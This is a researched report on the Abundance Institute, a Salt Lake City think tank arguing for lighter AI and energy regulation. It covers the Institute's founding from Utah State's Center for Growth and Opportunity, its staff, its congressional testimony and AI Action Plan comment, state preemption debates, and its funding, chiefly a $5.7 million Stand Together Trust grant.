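# The Abundance Institute: founding, mission and history since 2023

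## From a university research center to a new nonprofit, 2018 to 2024

The Abundance Institute is a nonprofit think tank in Salt Lake City, Utah. It argues for fewer legal and cultural barriers to emerging technology, and most of its work concerns artificial intelligence (AI) and energy. Christopher Koopman, a lawyer who has long worked in technology policy research, founded it with colleagues from the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), a research center at Utah State University. He is its chief executive. The Abundance Network, the Abundance Foundation and the Inclusive Abundance Initiative are different organizations with similar names.

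A think tank studies public policy and tries to bring its conclusions to policymakers, and much of this work is conversation. Neil Chilson, the Institute's head of AI policy, said in *Neil Chilson Helps Turn Knowledge Into Benefits for Humanity*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, that he talks to state and federal legislators about what AI promises, which risks they have heard of, and whether existing law already deals with them. In the states, he often starts with a local think tank whose staff know the legislators. His rule is "Be there, be brief, and be gone," because many state legislators hold other jobs and have little time.

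The Institute is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, so donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. It may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns.

The Abundance Institute's name places it in the abundance movement, a loose set of writers, think tanks and politicians who want to remove rules that limit the supply of housing, energy, infrastructure and technology. The movement crosses party lines. The notes to *Abundance and collapse, with Eli Dourado*, an episode of the podcast The Permanent Problem with the Institute's first chief economist, list "supply-side progressives," "conservative futurists" and "state capacity libertarians" (people who favor markets but want a government competent enough to support them). *Abundance and Dynamism*, an outline of the agenda from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, contrasts it with redistribution and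 calls for growth to relieve shortages and lower costs. The movement became more widely known after the Institute's launch. Legal Planet's *The Path to Abundance, Part I* (2026) counts the book *Abundance*, by two journalists, among the most popular nonfiction of 2025. By spring 2026 Democrats were quarreling over the idea, and Axios' *New group plots 2028 "Abundance" agenda* (2026) reported that some on the party's left see it as a rebranding by corporate-friendly colleagues.

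### Koopman's route through Mercatus and Utah State

Koopman moved to Washington, D.C., after law school. He was a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University in Virginia, and directed its technology policy program, according to *Christopher Koopman* from the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO). He also taught at George Mason's law school, and in 2016 Forbes put him on its "30 Under 30" list for law and policy. He moved his family to Utah in 2018, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, and helped launch the CGO, where he became executive director. In 2021 Governor Spencer Cox appointed him to a four-year term on the state's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission.

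He said he left because he was impatient with research. He told the University of Utah that after years of studying technology policy, he asked himself whether he wanted to keep observing the problems or fix them. "Several of us decided to roll up our sleeves and fix the problems," he said.

The CGO described its work as research into how institutions can ignite economic growth and widen opportunity, but its fellows already argued in public for particular policies, so the Institute was not a sharp break. The Senate Rules Committee's *Biography* of Chilson, from his time at the CGO, lists a comment to a federal agency on AI accountability and a 2023 newspaper article against pausing AI development. The Institute added a program for changing culture as well as law, and it is not part of a university. Chilson's testimony for the CGO carried a notice that his views were not necessarily those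 of Utah State University, a public institution.

### When the Institute began

The Abundance Institute launched publicly in April 2024, according to Chilson, who told Federal News Network that November, "we launched back in April." The Institute's LinkedIn page also gives 2024 as its founding year. Neither date establishes when the Institute was legally formed. *Abundance Institute*, a donation page on the fundraising site Every.org, confirms its 501(c)(3) status and lists its employer identification number, 93-2592059, but doesn't give the date of incorporation or of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling that recognized its tax exemption. Those two dates and the exact day of the launch remain unconfirmed.

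However, the Institute was already working before April. On March 27, 2024, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) responded in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* to a federal request for views on AI models with downloadable weights, the learned numbers that make a model run. They wrote that the Institute was already building AI tools on an open model from the French company Mistral, and they cited a policy paper it planned to publish later that year. The Institute had presumably existed for some months by then, since it had staff, software projects and forthcoming papers.

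The Abundance Institute's identification number is lower than that of the Inclusive Abundance Initiative (93-3864714), and Cause IQ's *Inclusive Abundance Initiative* lists revenue and spending for that group in 2023. If the IRS works through a series roughly in order, the Institute received its number first, probably in 2023. This is a guess from two numbers and doesn't show when the Institute was incorporated. The Cause IQ profile also gives 2024 as the year the Initiative formed, despite its 2023 accounts, so "founded" years in online listings may be unreliable.

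Chilson's biographies help date when people moved from the CGO to the Institute. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Committee on Rules and Administration*, Chilson (2023) introduced himself on September 27, 2023 as a senior fellow at the CGO. On March 27, 2024, he signed the federal comment for the Institute. BBB National Programs' *Neil Chilson*, a speaker biography for a 2024 conference, seems to date from the middle of the move. Its heading lists him as "Senior AI Advisor" at the Institute, but the text below describes him as still leading work at the CGO. Either he held both posts for a while or the text was out of date.

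By early May 2024 Chilson had the AI policy job, and Global Player used that title to introduce him as a guest on a podcast by Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House. His biography for the conference Freedom and Progress 2024, online by that October, described his work at the CGO in the past tense. Aspen Digital's *Neil Chilson* calls him a "founding member" of the Institute, so the timing of his move is a fair guide to when it was founded, though his colleagues may have left the CGO earlier or later than he did. Most likely, the Institute was registered in 2023, its staff moved over during the following winter, and it opened publicly in April 2024.

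### The argument about fear

In the March 2024 comment the Institute described its purpose as "creating the policy and cultural environment where emerging technologies can develop and thrive," so as to expand human prosperity perpetually. The word "cultural" matters there. In a copy of its website from November 2024, the Abundance Institute opened with the sentence "Fear is costing us our future" and set out four lines of work:

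- finding and developing talent;
- supporting a community of optimists, founders and innovators;
- shaping public policy before a technology goes mainstream;
- moving the popular story about technology from pessimism to optimism.

Only one of these is policy work in the ordinary sense, though the emphasis may have shifted since. Stand Together's *KAP* (2026), a job advertisement for an energy analyst at the Institute, still mentions "legal and social space" for technology but puts more weight on finding and removing regulatory barriers.

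The program's rationale depends on timing. When a technology is new, people can easily imagine what might go wrong, but most of the companies and customers who would benefit do not exist yet and so cannot speak up. Legislators who act at that point act on fear, and their rules can stop a technology before anyone has seen what it is good for. The Institute implies, but does not state, that this loss is hard to notice because people do not miss products they never had. Koopman presents the Institute as an advocate for "the businesses, industries, and innovators that don't exist yet." The Institute also wants to start early for this reason, and its website asked how different the discussion of AI would be if better conversations had begun ten years before.

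In an interview with City Journal (2024), Eli Dourado, the institute's first chief economist, measured abundance by total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given quantity of labor and capital. He prefers it to gross domestic product because a country could raise its GDP by having everyone work twice the hours and give up leisure. By his figures, total factor productivity grew about 2 percent a year from roughly 1920 to 1973, and again from 1995 to 2005, but only a little over half a percent a year under President Biden. Dourado thinks many of the obstacles to faster growth are self-imposed, whereas economists used to look for the remedy in more research. His clearest example is housing, where builders could put up more homes with existing technology if they were allowed to.

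His other example shows how a rule can block a technology before any benefit appears. SpaceX began work on its giant Starship rocket by flying a crude test vehicle, Starhopper, a short way up and to the side in the desert. It then built and tested better versions until it could catch a returning booster with the launch tower. Nobody could start the same way with nuclear power, say by building a rough $5 million reactor in three months to gather data, because US rules required a fully licensed reactor first. The requirement prevents the experiment that might show a design to be safe and useful. This argument is stronger than the general complaint about pessimism because it rests on a specific rule and mechanism. But the rocket is an easier case than most, since a failed test in an empty desert endangers few people, while a failed reactor might contaminate the ground for a long time.

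Koopman's favorite precedent is the World Wide Web. The University of Utah's account describes the web of the early 1990s as free and unregulated, credits that freedom with the explosive growth that followed, and presents the Institute as an attempt to recover the same conditions for AI. Light regulation was one of several reasons the web grew quickly. Public funding was another, and the same article mentions that the university hosted the fourth node of Arpanet, the internet's forerunner, which the US Defense Department paid for. Chilson told Federal News Network that leading AI companies, unlike the early internet firms, were "overly cautious" and had built a whole safety ecosystem around their models. He saw this as a reason to worry less about misuse, though a skeptic could take it as a sign that the people closest to AI see dangers that the web's builders did not.

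One objection is that some early fears proved right. The university's article lists only alarms that now look silly: that reading in bed would ruin the eyes, bicycles would cause appendicitis, radio would soften the brain, and chess and crosswords were pernicious wastes of time. It leaves out leaded gasoline, which Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician, and other public health scientists warned against in 1925. American drivers could still buy it for road cars seventy years later. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, as summarized in ProMarket's *Abundance*, makes a related charge against the abundance movement as a whole, that its members leave out the harm to third parties that many of the rules they dislike exist to prevent.

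The Institute has no full reply to this on record, but its staff have given parts of one. The university's article describes the goal as giving officials better information sooner, so that they can weigh risks "perceived or real" and fears "founded or unfounded," which at least concedes that some fears are founded. Chilson goes further in his interview with Issues in Science and Technology, where he accepts the textbook case for regulation, a factory that pollutes a river and leaves others to bear the cost. He says policy should put that cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which is often the factory. He adds that officials who believe they can control a complex system may make its unintended effects worse.

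In their federal comment, he and Logan Whitehair, a researcher at the Institute, turned this into a rule for AI. They argued that the state should punish concrete harms from particular uses after they occur, and should not restrict models in advance for being open. That works when a victim can identify the harm and its source in reasonable time. Enforcement after the fact is worst at handling harms like lead poisoning, which was slow and spread thinly over millions of people. The early statements do not settle the main disagreement, which is whether AI's harms will be more like fraud or more like lead poisoning.

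### The first staff and fellows

The November 2024 copy of the Institute's website lists 11 staff and 12 outside fellows. It was hosted at a web developer's preview address, not the Institute's own, so it could be a draft. Other records support parts of it. For example, Whitehair's name appears on the March comment, and the university described a "scrappy team of 12."

At least five of the 11 had worked at the CGO: Koopman, Chilson, Eli Dourado, Taylor Barkley and Josh T. Smith. The sources are Koopman's biography; *About Neil* (2025), a biography of Chilson on file with the US House; the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Eli Dourado* and *Taylor Barkley*; and IEEE PES's *Josh T. Smith*.

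| Name | Role at the Institute | Role at the CGO | Earlier employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Koopman | Chief executive | Executive director | Mercatus Center |
| Eli Dourado | Chief economist | Senior research fellow | Mercatus Center; a supersonic aviation startup |
| Taylor Barkley | Director of public policy | Director of technology and innovation | Mercatus Center; Competitive Enterprise Institute; Stand Together |
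| Neil Chilson | Head of AI policy | Senior research fellow | Federal Trade Commission; Stand Together |
| Josh Smith | Energy policy lead | Ran research programs | Strata Policy |

The other six were May Kennedy (chief of staff), Parker Jeppesen (public affairs), Kayla Harris (community manager), Richard Evans (senior economist), Andy Kidd (partnerships) and Whitehair. Their previous employers are harder to establish, so five is a minimum. The five held nearly all the senior policy posts, and the Institute looks much like the CGO's technology and energy staff under a new name, with people added for publicity, events and fundraising partnerships.

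Their professional ties predate their work in Utah. Koopman and Dourado each directed the technology policy program at Mercatus, and Barkley did technology policy outreach there. Chilson and Barkley both came to the CGO from Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Charles Koch founded, where Chilson had guided technology policy grants. Chilson has a master's degree in computer science as well as a law degree, and was chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency. Dourado has since left to run strategic investments at Astera.

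Seven of the 12 fellows were at universities, including the legal scholars Jane Bambauer of the University of Florida and Orly Lobel of the University of San Diego, and the economist David Teece of the University of California, Berkeley. Others were there to work on the public story, the fourth line of work. Louis Anslow represented Pessimists Archive, a collection of past alarms about new technology. Jason Feifer edited *Entrepreneur* magazine, and J. Storrs Hall had written *Where's My Flying Car?*, a book about technologies that never arrived.

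## Growth into a Washington policy voice, 2024 to 2026

Neil Chilson had testified to Congress at least twice before the Institute launched. The second time, on March 21, 2024, he addressed a House subcommittee on technology under the title "Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence." President Biden's order had directed federal agencies to work on AI risks. Six days after the hearing, Chilson signed the Institute's comment on open models. He cites the March testimony in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his 2025 statement to Congress.

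Institute staff published steadily over the following year. The reading list in Chilson and Smith's *Comment on Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the federal government on AI policy, includes Institute papers on panics over AI and on open-source machine learning (both May 2024), solar power (July), and the politics of anti-technology feeling (September). In August, Chilson wrote about the lessons of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. Christopher Koopman and Eli Dourado argued against federal licensing of small nuclear reactors in the Wall Street Journal on January 5, 2025, and later that month Koopman asked in the Houston Chronicle whether Texas might stifle its AI boom. The Institute's own audience was still small, with 620 followers on its LinkedIn page that January.

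### The University of Utah partnership

The University of Utah announced a partnership with the Institute, probably in 2025. KSL's *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute* dates the announcement only to a Thursday, but the university's own article mentions the school's 175-year history, and the university was founded in 1850.

The Institute's role is to advise on the barriers that keep new technologies from reaching the market and to help shape the rules around research, beginning with AI and energy. The University of Utah says it provides credibility, access to experts whose research has run into regulatory obstacles, and chances to promote fields where it may be an emerging leader. The two will also share what they know about the "true risks and rewards" of new discoveries, KSL reported.

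The university calls the Institute, then a team of 12, an independent organization, which is a looser tie than the CGO had with Utah State. Neither announcement mentions money or gives the university a say in the Institute's positions. For a year-old group that argues for lighter regulation, the added credibility was probably more useful than access to academics, since its staff already knew many.

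### The comment on the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Biden's order when he took office in January 2025. In February, his administration asked the public for ideas for the AI Action Plan it was writing. Chilson and Josh Smith, the Institute's energy policy lead, submitted a comment on March 14. The Institute's name appears at the top, but a notice below it states that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily the Institute's. Chilson's April 2 testimony carries the same notice, although it calls the comment "our response."

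Chilson and Smith addressed state law first. State legislatures had more than 700 AI bills before them by the end of February, and the two expected over 1,000 by the end of the sessions. They asked the president for an executive order declaring that the country should have one light set of AI rules. The order would have agencies specify when a state's AI laws would cost it federal money, including funds for broadband and chip manufacturing, and give faster permits to projects in states friendly to AI. It would also exempt federal contractors from state AI rules that hindered their work.

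They also wanted the Justice Department to support private lawsuits under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states even when Congress has passed no law. From Congress they sought federal preemption, meaning a national law that displaces state ones, and three further protections:

- a "negative liability" law, limiting what the developer of a general-purpose model owes when somebody else misuses it;
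- a safe harbor, which would exempt developers from other rules if they followed a short list of practices;
- a "right to compute," under which government could restrict private computing only for a compelling reason and by narrow means.

The liability request assumes that a developer builds a general tool and usually doesn't control what a deployer, the company that turns it into a product, does with it. If courts hold the developer responsible anyway, it will restrict the model to guard against uses it cannot foresee, and small or open-source developers will suffer most because they cannot afford the lawsuits. This argument is persuasive for a deepfake made with an ordinary image generator, but weaker when the danger comes from a capability that only the developer could have tested for or removed. The comment does not address that case.

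Chilson and Smith called for the White House to review every proposed federal AI regulation and weigh its costs against its benefits. They proposed a "sandbox," in which agencies would temporarily relax particular rules while a company tests a product, and cited Utah's AI Learning Laboratory as a precedent. They also wanted the government to open its unstructured data (text, images and audio not organized into tables) for AI training, and to rename the AI Safety Institute the AI Standards Institute.

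The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan matched the comment in several places but did not go as far in others.

| Request in the March comment | What the July plan contained |
|---|---|
| Make some federal money depend on a state's AI rules | Agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds |
| Preempt restrictive state laws through Congress | No call for such a law; Washington should leave "prudent" state laws alone |
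| Limit developers' liability for misuse by others | No equivalent |
| Create a sandbox across federal agencies | Sandboxes or "centers of excellence," with help from regulators |
| Open federal data and publicly funded research | Federally funded researchers should disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their work |
| Exempt more energy projects from long environmental reviews | New exemptions for data center projects |
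| Open federal land to energy development | Federal land for data centers and the power plants that serve them |
| Connect new power plants and large users to the grid within a year | Faster connection for reliable power sources, without the one-year goal |

This overlap is poor evidence of influence. The White House received more than 10,000 comments, and technology companies and market-minded think tanks shared many of the Institute's goals. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told a House subcommittee that American developers risked being squeezed between European regulation and "excessive state and local mandates." Thierer had also written the Institute's May 2024 paper on AI panics with Taylor Barkley and Nirit Weiss-Blatt, so the two organizations' views were hardly independent. Chilson and Smith cited an agenda that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in February.

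The institute's influence would be easier to see in its unusual requests, such as a right to compute and a ban on federal websites blocking automated data collection, but the plan includes neither. Even borrowed wording would be hard to trace, because a notice in the comment lets the government reuse its contents without attribution.

The closest match to the March comment came on December 11, 2025, when Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some broadband money at risk for states with laws the administration considered onerous. The comment had proposed a litigation strategy and conditions on broadband money. But Senate Republicans had tried to tie broadband funds to state AI rules in June, so the order had more obvious sources in Congress.

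### Permits, the grid and small reactors

In the energy half of the comment, Chilson and Smith treat delay as the main obstacle to powering AI. Two out of three federal environmental reviews ran past the two-year legal limit. Those finished in 2024 took 3.8 years on average, but the median was 2.2 years, so the typical review was only slightly late and a minority were very late. Chilson and Smith wanted agencies to consider only direct and foreseeable effects, work at the same time, and exempt routine upgrades. Their model for the grid was Texas, which added 25 gigawatts of capacity from 2021 to 2023, against 15 in the next fastest region. Texas connects new plants quickly on the condition that the grid operator may order them to cut output when the lines are full. Elsewhere, new plants often have to wait for studies and costly upgrades before they connect. The comment does not mention "American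 Abundance Zones," another Institute proposal whose details remain unconfirmed.

On nuclear power, the comment mainly targeted the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. Regulators combine it with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable," and the comment argued that this gives them no point at which to stop: if a plant becomes cheaper to run, they can conclude that it can afford more protection. In May 2025, Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider both standards, though nuclear advocates had attacked them for years before the Institute existed. The comment also asked the administration to settle a lawsuit by Utah, Texas and the startup Last Energy in the plaintiffs' favor. The plaintiffs argued that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 leaves small, safe reactors outside the commission's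 licensing power. A win would make it easier to build the cheap test reactors that Dourado had in mind. To show what regulation costs, Chilson and Smith compared Connecticut Yankee, which took five years and $1 billion in today's money, with the Vogtle project in Georgia, which took 14 years and over $30 billion. The comparison exaggerates the effect of regulation, because Vogtle's bill covers two much larger reactors of a new design, and their main contractor went bankrupt during construction.

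### Two hearings in two days

Chilson testified before two House subcommittees on April 1 and 2, 2025. His April 1 testimony to the Oversight Committee's subcommittee on economic growth, energy policy and regulatory affairs was titled "Building the Launchpad for an AI Moonshot." He cited it the next day to support his claim that continued US leadership in AI faces important challenges.

At the April 2 hearing on competition, held by the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on regulation and antitrust, Chilson argued that AI had plenty of competition and that overregulation was the biggest threat to it. He cited a map of the industry showing 2,011 companies, 578 of them new since the previous year's edition. Eleven developers had reached the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released unexpectedly efficient models. Amazon's share of cloud computing had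 fallen from 33 to 30 percent as Microsoft and Google gained. He added that open models help newcomers, who can adapt a strong model without paying to train one.

Chilson relied on theory for his claims about the harm done by regulation. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often shape regulation to keep rivals out. Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Chilson expected conflicting state laws to multiply that cost. By then he had counted more than 900 state AI bills.

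Chilson's evidence that the industry was competitive is stronger than his evidence that regulation threatened it. Most of the growth he described took place in 2023 and 2024, and Biden's order, which he blamed for putting the industry on "the wrong path," was in force for all of 2024. He could reply that agencies had not yet turned much of the order into binding rules, but then it is weak evidence of how regulation affects competition. His long list of companies may also overstate how competitive the industry was. He acknowledged that models have large returns to scale, because serving one more user costs little once a company has trained the model, and many of the firms on his map depended on Nvidia's chips and three big cloud providers.

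Chilson returned to the House in 2026 with a written statement for an Energy and Commerce subcommittee on June 30. He cited reports that Chinese models were closing the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as draft bills on open-source AI and quantum computing (Chilson, 2026). By then he had addressed subcommittees of three House committees in 15 months. This is good evidence of access, but committees tend to invite witnesses whose views members already know and like. The evidence of access to the White House is weaker, since anyone could file a comment on the Action Plan.

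### One national rule, or fifty

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. Longe and Barkley (2025) still defended it in an article dated July 2, *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, writing that the opposition proved the need for federal preemption. Barkley was the Institute's director of public policy, and Edward Longe worked at the James Madison Institute, another think tank. They noted that 260 state legislators, 40 attorneys general and more than 100 organizations had worked together against the ban, and asked why states that could organize so well could not agree on common AI rules.

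Their better argument was that, under the ban, states could still prosecute fraud, discrimination or invasion of privacy, using existing laws or new ones that applied whatever technology the offender used. States would lose only the power, they wrote, to treat the same wrong differently because AI was involved. They also argued that SB 1047 would in effect have set policy for the other 49 states, because most large AI companies have their headquarters in California.

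A group of state legislators and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued the opposite while Congress was considering the ban. In *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*, Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues replied to an article by Thierer and Kevin Frazier, but their arguments apply equally to Barkley's similar article. They said that because Congress had passed almost nothing, the real choice was between state laws and no lasting AI law at all, rather than between a patchwork of state laws and one coherent federal law. The ban would have blocked Colorado's law on AI in important decisions about consumers and employees, and twenty states' election deepfake laws, without replacing them. They said they would welcome a federal law "with teeth" but did not expect one.

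The legislators had the stronger argument while the proposal was a bare ban. General laws can deal with fraud that uses AI, but they don't require a company to test a model or disclose how it makes decisions, and those duties were much of what the states were trying to add. The opponents of state regulation also relied heavily on the number of bills. Longe and Barkley counted more than 1,000 in 2025, but most bills never become law, and SB 1047 was vetoed. An estimate of what the laws in force cost companies would have been more useful, but neither side gave one. Gonzalez and colleagues only asserted that the costs were modest.

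In March 2026, the White House released a four-page National Policy Framework for AI, which asked Congress to pair preemption with other measures. *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* (Chilson, 2026), published in April, compared the framework to the term sheet that opens a business negotiation. Chilson pointed out that six of its seven sections deal with matters other than preemption, including child safety, fraud, intellectual property and the effect of data centers on electricity bills. Under the framework, states would keep their general laws, their zoning powers over AI infrastructure and control of their own use of AI. He argued that a model trained in one state is deployed in all of them, so the strictest state could set the standard for people who never voted for its legislators.

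This partly addresses the legislators' complaint, because it offers federal protections in place of state ones. But if Congress passed preemption before enacting those protections, the country would have the arrangement that the Senate rejected.

Chilson also denied that preemption would give AI companies immunity, since they would still face ordinary lawsuits under general law. That fairly describes the framework as he presents it. But a year earlier, in April 2025, he had recommended to Congress negative liability laws to protect developers from claims over misuse by others, which would be a partial immunity. The Institute's staff also want more than uniform rules. Longe and Barkley praised the European Union for giving companies a single set of rules, while Chilson had told Congress that Europe's rules were protectionist. A strict national law would end the patchwork too, but Chilson and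 Smith had specified "light touch, permissionless, and innovator-led."

### Staff and activities by the end of 2026

The most prominent person to leave was Dourado, who joined the Astera Institute, a California foundation that funds science and technology. His Astera staff biography doesn't date the move, but he was still writing with Koopman in January 2025. It is unclear whether the Abundance Institute named another chief economist. EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, lists Nick Loris, president of the energy and climate group C3 Solutions, as an energy fellow at the Abundance Institute. Chilson was still head of AI policy in April 2026. The full staff list at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

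The Institute evidently wanted staff in Washington by 2026. Its LinkedIn page showed only Salt Lake City in January 2025, but Stand Together's 2026 advertisement for an energy analyst at the Institute lists an office in Washington, D.C., as the workplace. The advertisement states a preference for someone who can work there in person but allows for possible remote work for an exceptional candidate. It gives no address, and the office might belong to a partner organization. Much of the analyst's work would concern state energy policy, with federal matters second.

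The Institute also continued its cultural work. In June 2026 it was releasing *Everyday Abundance*, a podcast in which the writers Virginia Postrel and Charles C. Mann trace the history of ordinary activities such as brushing teeth and doing laundry. The episodes support the Institute's case for technology without mentioning legislation. The one on the washing machine describes how much of their lives millions of people, mostly women, once spent washing clothes by hand.

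That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which directly challenged the institute's position on AI by proposing to outlaw systems far more capable than people. Like-minded groups responded within days. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) called the bill's measures among the most radical that American legislators had ever proposed. James Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, treated the calls for a ban as a problem within the movement itself. No response from the Abundance Institute has been found, but it may well have published one, since Chilson and Barkley often write about AI legislation.

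Energy legislation moved closer to what the Institute had asked for. In November, Atmos' *The Unlikely Allies Behind Congress' New Energy Deal* described a compromise known as BAAJA that would speed up solar projects and data centers. On December 1, 2026, Congress passed a sweeping permitting reform bill, and the abundance movement claimed credit, according to a Politico report quoted on Political Wire's page for the book *Abundance*. Permitting had been one of the Institute's causes since at least the March 2025 comment, but whether it contributed to the bill is undocumented.

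## Legal structure, finances and the question of funders

The Abundance Institute is a 501(c)(3) charity with the employer identification number 93-2592059. Charity Navigator's *Center for Growth and Opportunity* lists the CGO, also a charity, under a different number, 45-3564310, so the two are separate legal entities.

Some sources still list the Institute in or near Logan, the northern Utah city where Utah State University has its main campus. One funder's list of 2024 grants gives the Institute a post office box in Logan, with the same ZIP code as the CGO, and a directory of Utah nonprofits places it in North Logan. The Institute's donation page, *Abundance Institute*, lists its location as Salt Lake City.

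Koopman's is the only confirmed name among the officers and board members. Whether the Institute has an affiliated lobbying group is also unconfirmed. Many think tanks have one, usually a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, which can lobby without limit but can't offer its donors a tax deduction.

### The 2024 return

Most sizable charities must file a Form 990 every year and show it to anyone who asks. The form covers income, spending, assets, the number of employees, the board and the pay of top staff. A charity also names its large donors to the IRS on an attachment called Schedule B, but it may remove the names from the public copy. A reader can therefore usually learn how much a charity received in gifts but not who gave them.

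Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, the directory that gives the North Logan address, lists only one return for the Institute, for 2024, with revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. The Institute probably received its identification number in 2023. The directory may list no return for that year because the Institute had almost no income, as charities that normally take in $50,000 or less can file a short electronic notice instead, or because the directory is incomplete.

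The Institute's spending, staff count and executive pay for 2024 are unconfirmed, but its revenue and year-end assets are known. Any revenue it kept should appear among those assets, so it must have spent at least $5.6 million, unless it began the year in debt. At that rate, the assets would have lasted little more than three months.

This was a large budget for a small staff. The November 2024 copy of the Institute's website lists 11 people, or roughly $500,000 or more per person. Salaries probably accounted for only part of the budget, and the rest could have gone to fellows, events, software, media work or grants to others.

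A charity can choose a test that ties its lobbying limit to its spending. With the Institute's $5.6 million budget, the limit would be about $430,000 a year, but it is unconfirmed whether the Institute chose this test. Much of its policy work would not count toward the limit, because tax law's definition of lobbying excludes comments to agencies on proposed regulations and technical advice that a congressional committee requests in writing.

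### The grant from Stand Together Trust

Charities can keep their donors' names private, but a charity that makes grants must list the organizations it supports. The *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025) of Stand Together Trust, a grantmaking charity in the Stand Together network, lists a grant of $5,720,600 to the Abundance Institute. The entry includes the Institute's identification number, which rules out organizations with similar names.

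The stated purpose is "General Operating," so the Institute could spend the money on any of its charitable work. This description doesn't show how much went to AI, energy or the cultural program. The trust's grant letters prohibit lobbying and political uses, and may require the recipient to report how it used the money. The lobbying restriction has limited effect because a grant that pays for rent and salaries frees other income for lobbying.

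If the Institute's return covers the same calendar year as the trust's, the grant supplied about 81 percent of its revenue and other sources supplied about $1.4 million. The percentage is uncertain because the directory does not give the Institute's accounting period, and charities often record a multiyear pledge as revenue when the donor makes it, before the cash arrives. Still, the trust was by far the largest known source of money in the Institute's launch year.

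The grant was also large by the trust's standards. Stand Together Trust gave about $132 million to 222 organizations in 2024, and only three received more than the Institute: an education fund, a free speech group and Khan Academy. Several smaller grants went to groups that had employed the Institute's staff or worked with them.

| Recipient | Grant in 2024 | Stated purpose | Connection to the Institute |
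|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute | $5,720,600 | General operating | |
| C3 Solutions | $450,000 | General operating | Its president is an energy fellow at the Institute |
| Center for Growth and Opportunity | $395,318 | "KAP" | Former employer of at least five of the Institute's first staff |
| Niskanen Center | $220,000 | General operating | Published an outline of the abundance agenda |
| R Street Institute | $215,908 | General operating | Its analyst Adam Thierer co-wrote an Institute paper |
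| Mercatus Center | $71,730 | General operating | Former employer of Koopman, Dourado and Barkley |
| James Madison Institute | $22,800 | "KAP" | Its analyst Edward Longe co-wrote an article with Barkley |

The Institute received about four times as much as the other six combined. When several of these groups take the same side on AI law, a shared donor makes their agreement weaker evidence of broad support, but it doesn't prove that they coordinate. The trust also gave money to the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group.

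The return does not define "KAP." Stand Together also used "KAP" as the title of its 2026 job advertisement for an energy analyst at the Institute, so the abbreviation probably refers to a program that places staff at other nonprofits. If so, some of the CGO's grant may have paid a few people's wages.

### Gifts to the CGO and Utah State University

The $395,318 grant to the CGO is not evidence of funding for the Institute. The CGO and the Institute are separate charities, and the grant dates from 2024, when the Institute's first staff had left the CGO or were leaving. How much the trust gave the CGO while Koopman ran it is unconfirmed.

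The Charles Koch Foundation, a related grantmaker, gave Utah State University $5 million in two grants between 2023 and 2024, making it the university's largest donor in Grantable's database, according to Grantable's *Utah State University*. But the purpose of the grants is unconfirmed, and the university could have spent the money on many things. The grants are therefore weak evidence about the funding of any one research center there, and even weaker evidence about the Institute's funding.

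### "Koch-backed"

LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people and organizations, describes the Institute as a "Koch-backed ecomodernist think tank." It gives no amount or date for the Koch funding, but the 2024 grant supports the claim of Koch backing.

Stand Together Trust, whose legal name is The Seminar Network, has close ties to the Koch family. Its directors include Brian Hooks, who runs Stand Together, and Charles Koch's son Chase, according to Civic Intelligence's *The Seminar Network Inc*. The trust took in $153 million in contributions in 2024. Of that, $63 million came from the Charles Koch Charitable Fund and $50 million from the Stand Together Foundation, another charity in the network. The public copy of its return withholds the names of the donors who gave the other $40 million.

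"Koch-backed" is therefore a fair description of the Institute in 2024. The $5.7 million cannot be attributed to Charles Koch personally, because the trust pools money from several donors. Calling the Institute "Koch-run" would also be unjustified, since a grant does not by itself give the donor control and the makeup of the board is unconfirmed.

The label "ecomodernist" fits less well. Ecomodernists believe that advanced technology, including nuclear power, can let people prosper while doing less damage to nature. That view resembles the Institute's energy work but does not cover AI, its other main subject.

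LittleSis also lists Neil Chilson as a former employee of Stand Together Trust, the Institute's largest known funder. But he and Taylor Barkley, another Stand Together alumnus, had both moved to the CGO before the Institute existed, so neither could have awarded the 2024 grant. The funder already knew them both, which helps explain why it would trust a new organization with so much money. Without the grant list, their former jobs would have been weak evidence that the Institute was "Koch-backed."

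The founders already held the Institute's views when they were at Mercatus and the CGO, so the money probably did not create those views. More likely, the trust chose people who already agreed with it and allowed them to work on a larger scale. Dependence on one donor is the more serious concern. The Institute gets four-fifths of its income from that donor and has about three months of reserves, so it would find it hard to take a position the donor strongly disliked. Whether this has ever influenced its work is unknown.

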